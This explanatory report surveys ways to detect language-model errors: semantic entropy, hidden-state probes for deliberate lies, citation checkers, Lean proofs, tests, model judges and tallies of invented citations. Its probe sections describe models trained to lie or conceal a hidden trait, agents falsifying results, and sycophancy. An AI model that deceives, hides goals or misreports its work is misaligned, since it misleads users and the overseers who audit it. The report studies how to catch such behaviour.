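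Results on newer models are weaker. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, tested 13 methods on seven sets of 30 to 200 questions. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62. Depending on the question set, 39% to 99% of the wrong answers were to questions where all the samples fell into one group, which makes the entropy zero.

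The grouping probably causes part of this failure. Pawar and colleagues grouped replies whose numerical representations were similar enough, and two replies that differ by one digit can have very similar representations. A variant that used degrees of similarity instead of groups raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques, so some of the replies on those tasks must have differed. But on finance and law questions and on a reading test, the variant's AUROC was only about 0.55.

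For GPT-5.4, the best method on each question set had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81, but no method was best on every set, and the sets were too small to rank methods with similar scores. Many methods used the probabilities the model gave its tokens, which can reveal doubt even when all samples agree. But in 21% to 56% of the wrong answers on which all samples agreed, one such measure of uncertainty was also low, below its typical value for right answers.

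The problem is clearest with common misconceptions, which TruthfulQA tests. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on that benchmark, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. The paper concludes that entropy detects uncertainty rather than incorrectness. The probes' advantage may come partly from the guarded style of the true answers. Less random sampling makes the problem worse. *HACK* (2025), which classifies errors by how certain the model is and whether it has the relevant knowledge, found that confident errors were more common when the Mistral models sampled at a lower temperature.

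### Probes for deliberate falsehood

A model may also write something it takes to be false. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect this, and Cooney later repeated their method. They gave a model true statements, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and trained the probe to identify the instruction from the hidden states at the statement's tokens. A reply's score is the average of the probe's scores over the reply's tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe would wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary replies.

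They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at that threshold. Cooney found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled across replies, not each reply's average score. Correcting the threshold lowered detection on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

A deeper weakness of the training method is that the probe may learn to recognise the instruction instead of dishonesty, because the statements are the same in both conditions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for such shortcuts using 8,916 replies from three models. Each model answered each question once as a normal assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a normal assistant, even if the character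 would believe the reply.

In the first test, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, both the true and the false reply followed the character's prompt. A third test set truth against following instructions. The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the reply was either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The AUROCs are for Llama-3.3-70B.

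| Probe | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, honest or dishonest instruction | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Cooney, asking "Did you lie?" and probing the reply | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

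The new probe's training data include cases in which the model must answer incorrectly to follow its instructions, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is more impressive because none of them were in its training data. Other shortcuts may remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three of the study's tests for known shortcuts, yet scored only 0.17 when both replies followed the character's prompt.

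Cooney trained 13 models to lie, including one that treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. It used the feminine "allée" when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 across the 13 trained models. The "Did you lie?" probe's median fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When a prompt instead of training made a model keep the gender secret, the first probe still scored only 0.50, while the second scored 0.85. Training therefore seems to explain only the second probe's decline, and the first probe doesn't detect this kind of lie at all.

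### What a flag is worth

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A detector catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 4% of the true ones. It flags 45 false claims and 38 true ones, so 54% of its 83 flags are correct. The 917 unflagged claims include 5 false ones.

If r is the share of claims that are false (the base rate), t the share of false claims the detector catches and f the share of true claims it wrongly flags, then

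share of flags that are right = r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

The same detector performs very differently when the base rate changes.

| False claims per 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | False claims among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 49 | 19% | 1 in 951 |
| 50 | 83 | 54% | 5 in 917 |
| 300 | 298 | 91% | 30 in 702 |

When a model makes few errors, most flags are false alarms, and people may start to ignore them. The flags are reliable when the model makes many errors, but then more than 4% of the claims that pass are false.

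The detector in the example is also better than most real ones. If its scores for true and false claims followed two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.98. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. On the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 27% of the false claims, or 14 of the 50, at a 4% false-alarm rate.

Even a very high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of falsification cases. At 1%, it detected only 18.9%.

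Users also need to know what a score means. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the share of answers that are right, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Calibrated scores don't necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones. If 95% of a model's answers are right, a program that gives every answer a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but can't identify a single error. Semantic entropy can rank answers well, but an entropy of 1.2 bits isn't a probability of error. Converting entropy into a probability requires a set of checked answers, and the result holds only for similar questions with a similar base rate. Pawar and colleagues warn that even methods that need no labelled training examples need representative data to set their thresholds.

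### False beliefs

Better probes could reduce many of these failures, but even a perfect probe of a model's beliefs would miss any falsehood the model believes. Suppose the model believes 20 of the 50 false claims in the example. A flawless lie detector could flag at most the other 30, which would leave 20 errors among the remaining 970 claims. It could reach the 90% detection rate assumed above only if the model believed no more than 5 of the 50.

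More information from inside the model can't fully solve this problem, because a claim can become false without any change in the model. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in September 2022. A model whose training text ended in 2021 would probably answer "Nur-Sultan". Given the same prompt, it would have the same hidden states in August 2022 as in October, so any probe would give the same reading, even though the answer was no longer correct in October.

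An error probe can do somewhat better than a belief detector because its training labels record which answers were right. It might learn that a model is often wrong about recent events, and give a low score to an answer even when the model is confident in it. The people who checked the training answers supplied that information, and it helps only with similar mistakes. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that confident mistakes are hard to recognise. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to identify different patterns of error. The probes easily picked out questions that produced many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but not those on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

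Tests of lie detectors usually leave out sincere errors. In his tests of prompted lies, Cooney kept only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and von Klinski and colleagues did the same. This makes sense for studying lies, since a model that doesn't know the answer can't lie about it in the relevant way. But the resulting scores don't measure how many sincere errors a detector would pass in ordinary use.

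### Which signal can catch which error

A model makes an error of knowledge when it has no settled answer or a false one. It makes an error of reporting when it has the right answer available but writes something else, whether through a slip or a lie. Sycophancy, or pleasing the user, is a special case of an error of reporting.

| Error | Semantic entropy | Error probe | Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
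| Knowledge: the model guesses | Often catches it | Often catches it on familiar tasks | Not designed for it |
| Knowledge: the model holds a false belief | Misses it if every sample agrees | Catches it only if it resembles errors in the training data | Misses it |
| Reporting: a slip | Catches it if the samples vary | Can catch it | Not designed for it |
| Reporting: a lie | Misses a consistent lie | Depends on the training data | Catches many prompted lies, few trained ones |
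| Pleasing the user | Misses it if the model gives way every time | Depends on the training data | Unreliable without examples of this error in training |

Orgad and colleagues found evidence of reporting errors by using their probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which the model showed no preference for the right answer. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still write a wrong one. But the probe was trained on many checked answers, so some of the improvement may come from what it learned about right answers in general.

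Ying and colleagues' truth probes were close to chance on sycophancy, but a user can check for it more simply by asking the question again in a new conversation without giving an opinion. If the answer changes, the opinion probably influenced it, though the user still has to find out which answer is right.

### Choosing what to check, and who can do it

These signals are most useful for deciding what to check first. In the example with 50 false claims, checking the 83 flagged claims would find 45 errors, while checking 83 at random would find about 4. A reviewer without time for all 83 can start with the highest scores. Pawar and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold according to how many cases reviewers can handle and how serious each kind of mistake is. Reviewers should check a claim about a drug dose even if it isn't flagged, because one of the five missed errors could be fatal.

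Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a system could automatically decline to answer, warn the user or search for sources when semantic entropy is high. Cooney thinks that moderately good lie detectors could help auditors look for hidden goals in a model if used alongside other tools. Auditors would then investigate further when a score is high, without assuming that a low score rules out hidden goals.

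Only the developer or someone running an open model can probe hidden states. A person using a commercial chatbot can ask a question ten times and compare the answers, but this takes ten times as much computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that detect the same kind of uncertainty with less computation, but they also need access to hidden states. Some commercial models provide token probabilities, though Pawar and colleagues could get only one candidate per token from GPT-5.4, so they couldn't see how likely the alternatives were.

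*AgentDecept* lacks access to the hidden states of Google's Gemini, so it runs Gemini's transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probes that model. The probe can flag text that GLM represents as deceptive, but it can't show what Gemini itself represented as true. Developers could instead compute a score from their own models' hidden states and show it to users.

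## Checking outputs with proofs, tests and fact-checking software

A signal inside the model can suggest which answers to check, but the check has to compare the answer with something outside the model. Software can do part of this by looking up a citation, searching the web for evidence, verifying a proof or running a program. An answer can pass one of these checks and fail others, as when a legal brief cites only real court cases but gets the law wrong.

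### Four levels of checking

Suppose a model writes this paragraph:

Asking a language model the same question several times can help detect its mistakes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that semantic entropy, a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning, predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one about 79% of the time. Even if all the answers agree, they may be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

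The paragraph cites one source for its three claims. A reader can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claims, whether the claims are correct, and whether the paragraph leaves out anything important.

| Claim | Source exists? | Source says so? | Correct? | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 | Yes | Yes, as an average over 30 combinations of models and tasks | Yes, if the experiment was sound | Pawar and colleagues' AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.62 with GPT-5.4 |
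| Ten repetitions catch most mistakes | Yes | No, an AUROC isn't the share of mistakes caught | Depends on how many false alarms the user accepts | The false-alarm rate |
| If all ten answers agree, the answer is correct | Yes | No, the method detects answers that vary | No, a model can answer "Sydney" ten times | Mistakes that the model repeats |

A program that only looked up the citation would pass all three claims. One that also compared them with the paper's text would pass only the claim about the AUROC, which is true but would mislead someone who plans to use the method on a newer model.

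Lawyers face the same four problems. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs a free database of court opinions. Its lookup tool catches invented cases. Someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the point at issue. A citator, a database that tracks how later courts treated a decision, can show that the case has been overturned. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute is likely to notice that a brief has dropped a strong argument or conceded too much. Invented cases get the most attention. According to a public database that Hicks cites, courts have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers.

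### Looking up citations

Scientists cite invented sources too. The company GPTZero examined the 4,841 papers that passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them. Conferences now use software to look for such citations. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well such software works on 2,526 bibliography entries. Some are real, and the others contain one of 14 kinds of error, from a made-up DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) to a title that is wrong by a word or two.

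The table gives results on 1,119 of these entries. The last column uses the base-rate formula for flags and assumes that 2% of a conference's references are bad, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Good references wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
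| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater, a program with fixed rules | 82% | 5% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain entries | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it catch more bad references, but it also flagged more good ones. No database lists every paper, and the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. It would be better to flag a reference only when it appears in none of the databases or when its details conflict with the database record.

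The combination in the last row avoids most false alarms because the rules settle the clear cases and the language model checks only the rest. Among 1,000 references, including 20 bad ones, it would flag all or nearly all of the bad ones and about 36 good ones, while GPT-5.1 with database searches would flag about 468 good ones. Small models are cheaper to run, but the smaller open models in the study flagged more than 95% of entries, which leaves almost the whole list for a person to check.

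The combination's score is probably too high. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper bound. They also made most of the bad entries by altering real ones, and nearly all the entries in the main test come from machine-learning conferences. The combination also ranks below bibtex-updater alone if a real paper listed under the wrong conference doesn't count as a fabricated citation.

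These tools check only bibliographic details. In the example paragraph, the best of them could confirm that Farquhar and colleagues' paper exists, but not that it supports any of the three claims.

### Searching for evidence

Software can easily check whether a quotation or number appears in a source, but deciding whether the source supports a claim is harder. For example, Farquhar and colleagues' paper reports an AUROC of 0.79, but a checker has to understand what an AUROC is to see that the figure doesn't support "most mistakes". To find out whether a claim is true, the checker must also look beyond the cited source.

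Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of such a search in *VEX-Bench*. They used seven language models and seven prompting methods to produce false or misleading news articles on 60 topics, including health, finance and politics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the web to check the articles' claims and the people and organisations they named.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Ratio |
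|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Average of all articles | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12 |

The two cheapest models were the only ones for which checking an article cost more than 100 times as much as writing it. The cost of checking varied little, so the ratio depends mainly on the cost of writing. Each article needed four or five searches at 2.5 cents each, which made up about two-thirds of the cost of checking. Checking one article cost only 18 cents, but a platform that checked a million a day would pay about $180,000 daily.

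The full cost is higher because these figures cover only what the software could do. Some articles attributed claims to real government agencies, and the checker could not determine whether those claims were true without an expert or unpublished data. But the articles were written to deceive, so an ordinary chatbot answer may be easier to check.

The study also illustrates a weakness of checking an article one claim at a time. In half of the tasks, the models rewrote a factual article to mislead. With one prompting method, the checker still found support for 83% of the claims in the rewritten articles, compared with about 96% in the originals. An article can mislead by changing a few facts or by arranging true ones in a misleading way, so a high share of supported claims isn't enough reason to trust it.

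### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof breaks a mathematical argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one mechanically. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes the aim as removing expertise and persuasion from the process. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. If its checker accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the definitions and axioms the proof uses. This holds whether a mathematician wrote the proof or a model found it by trial and error. The guarantee assumes that the checker has no relevant bug and that nobody has added an unjustified axiom.

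The theorem in Lean may not be the theorem that people care about. The ternary Goldbach conjecture, for example, states that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes:

for every odd n > 5, there are p, q and r such that p, q and r are prime and n = p + q + r

Suppose a model translates this into Lean but forgets to require that r be prime. The statement then has a trivial proof, with p = 2, q = 2 and r = n − 4, which Lean would correctly accept. Harald Helfgott's proof of the real conjecture grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal version of it passed the checker only in November 2026. Impossible conditions can also make a statement trivial to prove. Any claim about all odd numbers divisible by 4 is provable, because there are no such numbers.

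Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it relies on, with the intended theorem. This usually takes far less work than reading the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns whether a theory central to particle physics is mathematically sound. Five physicists checked whether the Lean version matched the problem, and in November they said they were satisfied. They "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

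A correct Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues, compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. It reports that the Lean code often puts stricter conditions on the derivatives of functions than the written proof does, for example in Lemma 8.6. A lemma proved under strict conditions may fail under looser ones, so the Lean code can't certify the written argument. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, mathematicians can trust the theorem but still can't rely on the paper to learn why it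 is true.

Until recently, translating a proof into Lean took experts a long time. Models can now do much of this work, with mixed results. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the output was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the translation was sound. Formalising older work also turns up mistakes that human reviewers missed. The company Axiom Math says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalising a famous theorem about finite groups.

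### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes Lean proofs for "many" of the results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share at 42%, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third. The manuscripts cover 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

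The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean would normally catch a sign error, which is easy to miss in a long manuscript.

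The best-supported result is the model's proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The proof has a Lean version, and an outsider has repeated the check. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for mistranslation. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which would imply the 7/8 result by a separate route. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reports that researchers have since verified this proof.

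Other results are less clear. In late November, experts still had not verified the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. The mathematician Dongryul Kim said the result had made his own work easier, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If either is wrong, this proof fails too, as three manuscripts did because of a single sign error.

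The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without Lean versions, which make up more than half. Experts will find many of these hard to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

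### Software tests

People test programs by running them on inputs whose correct output they know. A set of such tests can accept a wrong program and reject a right one. Suppose someone asks for a program that finds the median of an odd number of values and reports an error if the list is empty. The tester writes the first two tests in the table but doesn't think of the third.

| Test | Program A sorts the list and takes the middle entry | Program B takes the middle entry without sorting |
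|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 should give 2 | Passes | Passes |
| An empty list should give the message "No values" | Fails, because its message is "Empty list" | Passes |
| 3, 1, 2 should give 2 | Passes | Fails, because it gives 1 |

Under the tester's two tests, the correct program fails and the faulty one passes. The first test is too weak because its list happens to be in order already. The second is too strict because it requires wording that the request didn't specify. Both faults distort comparisons between models, since weak tests give credit to programs that only look right and overly strict ones penalise models for harmless choices.

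More tests reduce the first problem. The tester could generate thousands of random lists and compare the program's results with those of a slower program known to be correct. This would expose Program B almost at once, but it might miss a fault that appears only with very long lists. A formal proof can cover every possible input, but someone must state precisely what the program should do. If they require only that the result be a number from the list, Program B meets that requirement.

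Developers often let a model write the tests as well as the program. This helps catch slips, such as a reversed comparison. It helps much less if the model has misunderstood the request, because the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

### When one model judges another

Many answers have no proof or test, so developers often ask a second model to judge them. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) studies how to combine cheap judges with an expensive "oracle", a checker treated as always right. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each of 1,600 problems. Two small Qwen models were available as judges, at 10% and 20% of the oracle's cost.

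For each answer, their method picks one judge and combines its rating with the share of the other four answers that agree. It accepts the answer if the combined score is high, rejects it if the score is low, and asks the oracle if the score falls in between. It also sends the oracle a random sample of the answers it has accepted or rejected, because otherwise a judge that was too lenient would go undetected. It then adjusts the thresholds and learns which judge to use. The target was to accept at most 20% of wrong answers and reject at most 20% of right ones. An earlier method, included for comparison, could also consult the oracle in uncertain cases but used a single judge throughout.

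| Problems | Wrong answers accepted, smaller judge | Wrong answers accepted, larger judge | Wrong answers accepted, new method | Cost of new method, relative to asking the oracle every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 58% | 16% | 31% |
| Logic puzzles | 56% | 84% | 18% | 37% |
| Trivia | 40% | 33% | 20% | 28% |
| Algebra | 48% | 26% | 14% | 26% |

The new method met its targets at roughly a third of the full cost. A single small judge was far too lenient. On competition mathematics, the judges gave even wrong answers an average rating of about 0.83 out of 1. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, with high probability, the method's error rates stay close to the targets even if the problems change unpredictably, and that the gap shrinks as the method gathers more feedback.

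That guarantee depends on the oracle's accuracy. For the logic and algebra problems, the oracle was a program that compared each answer with the known solution. For competition mathematics and trivia, it was GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. If GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini make the same mistake, the experiment counts the wrong answer as right, and the reported error rate is too low. Agreement among the five answers doesn't prevent this, because the same model produced all five and can repeat its mistake.

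A simple calculation illustrates how much shared errors matter. Suppose a model gets 100 answers wrong, and each judge accepts 20% of wrong answers. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated, one judge lets 20 errors through, and two judges who must both approve let only 4 through. Now suppose instead that the judges share the false beliefs behind 50 of the errors. In general,

share of errors accepted = s + (1 − s)·aᵏ

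where s is the share of errors that rest on a shared belief, a is the chance that a judge accepts any other error, and k is the number of judges. One judge now accepts 60 errors and two accept 52. However many judges the developer adds, the number never falls below 50.

Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies can make the same mistake. When they tested 12 models on real papers from 2024 and 2025, eight of the models wrongly flagged 60% to 89% of the papers as fake. These models tend to treat a paper as fake if it appeared after their training, so a majority vote among them would reject most of the recent literature.

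A judge is more useful if it has evidence that the first model lacked, such as the text of the cited paper or the result of running the program. It also helps to ask the judge for a specific fault instead of a verdict. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the 722 manuscripts' major claims. The model called the claim "a serious hallucination", but that verdict alone gives no reason to reject the proof. Hansen and colleagues instead asked a model to show which passages of the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code disagree. Anyone who knows enough mathematics can compare those passages without trusting the model's judgement.

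### What software can settle

Software can settle a question when the standard is exact and everything needed to apply it is available. It can confirm that a sum is right, that a quotation appears word for word in a document, that a program gives the expected output on a particular input, or that a theorem written in Lean has a valid proof. A database lookup can confirm that a court case exists, but failing to find the case is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist, because the database may be incomplete.

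For most claims in ordinary prose, software can only screen for possible errors. It can flag a suspicious reference, find a newspaper report that contradicts the claim, or detect an apparent mismatch between the claim and its source, but any of these results can be wrong.

Checking whether an answer leaves out anything important is harder still. Software can check for an omission if someone has already listed what the answer should contain, as a tax form does. Without such a list, it can't detect that a legal brief leaves out the client's best argument. A correct proof can also come with a false claim about its importance. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions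 other people had already published. Lean could have confirmed all of those proofs without showing that they were not new.

Software also cannot determine what a person meant to ask for. Someone has to confirm that the formal theorem is the intended one, that the tests match the request, and, for a moral answer, that the principle behind the verdict is acceptable.

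## What happens when people do the checking

When software can't determine whether an answer is right, a person has to read it and decide. Court decisions and scientific papers partly record how often people submit work without checking it properly. Studies of reviewers help explain why, and show how much of the time saved by using a model is spent on checking.

### Invented cases in court

In April 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin noticed there was little data on how often material invented by AI reached the courts, and began the public database of court decisions that Hicks cites. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), it contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed an earlier version, from 12 October. Of its 1,492 US cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved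 lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

The number of cases worldwide seems to have stopped rising. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He mainly credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that he considers the total fairly small. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes the problem as accelerating, but it compares US cases in the first half of 2026 (574) with those in all of 2025 (526), and that comparison can't show a decline that began during 2026.

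The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but only 117 of its cases are from the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the additions therefore seem to be from earlier quarters, and the recent totals will probably rise.

The number of British cases is still rising. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three in February 2025 and had listed 100 by 28 October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He attributes 64% of them to people or companies without a lawyer (including lawyers representing themselves) and 18% to lawyers or their teams. The rest are mixed or unclear. His list includes suspected and disputed cases, so it isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's. Lee admits he was wrong to expect that better technology would have largely solved the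 problem by now.

These lists can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. That number is probably growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while cases fall, the error rate may be falling faster than the number of cases.

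The lists also leave out every error that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. Legal Reader reports an analysis of 3,609 errors that courts did notice, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misleading descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misleading descriptions may be much more common among the errors courts missed, because a citation lookup can't catch them. A falling count could therefore mean that models make fewer errors, or that more of their errors are hard to spot.

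Getting caught doesn't always make people more careful. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) describes how a British tribunal struck off a foreign lawyer in August 2026 who had used AI again after his first errors came to light. Judges make the same mistakes. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (Dechert, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that cited a non-existent appeal decision and attributed statements to people who didn't exist. A law clerk had used AI, and the court said the draft should never have gone out. An appeals court removed the judge from the case.

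### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific references are better suited to measuring a rate, because researchers can check every reference in a large set of papers, including those nobody has questioned. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for their titles in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and, for the difficult ones, Google Scholar.

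The title of a real source can be missing from all three because of a typing error or because the source is obscure. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of missing titles before ChatGPT's release as a baseline and attributed only the later increase to language models. For example, if 1.0% of titles were missing before and 1.4% are missing now, the estimated share of invented titles is 0.4%.

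| Collection | Field | Invented references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% |

Only SSRN comes close to the 2% that Kim and colleagues assumed when they tested citation checkers, although they counted more kinds of error. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend to August continued. Most affected papers contain only a few, which suggests that authors who are otherwise doing real research accept some of a model's suggestions without looking them up.

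An audit in The Lancet, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found far fewer fake references than Zhao and colleagues estimated. It identified 4,046 fakes in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026, according to ThePrint. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central had about 8,140 in August 2025 alone. The Lancet audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each paper it lists, and most invented papers probably have none. Topaz's team also checked how many of the references it flagged were really fake, but not how many fakes it had missed, as Practical Neurology notes, so its total is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues call their own estimate conservative too, though part of the increase they measured could come from real sources that the databases don't cover.

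Both studies found a steep rise. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that, in the Lancet audit, one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Reviewers don't stop most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't audit references. Journals send papers to experts, but when Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references to their published versions, 85.3% of those references were still there. Some of them may be real but obscure, and a reviewer would have no reason to remove those. Corrections after publication are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged haven't been corrected.

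Newer models may reduce the problem by inventing fewer references. In an analysis of 20 models that has not been peer reviewed, the newest ones almost never invented any, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*. Topaz responded that invented references in papers have still increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. Papers take months to appear, so those from early 2026 partly reflect the models of 2025. Real references can also contain errors. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the model supplied 2,736 references on orthopaedic surgery, of which 7% were invented and only 49% were correct in every detail.

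### How much of the output needs review

If people had to check everything a model writes, they would often save little time. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), an independent researcher's study of document work in finance, estimates how much of that checking they could skip. Ahuja gave four models six tasks, such as extracting the fees from a fund's documents, checking names against a watch list, and working out whether a closing balance matches the listed transactions and, if not, by how much it differs. Each model did every task three times in each of three set-ups.

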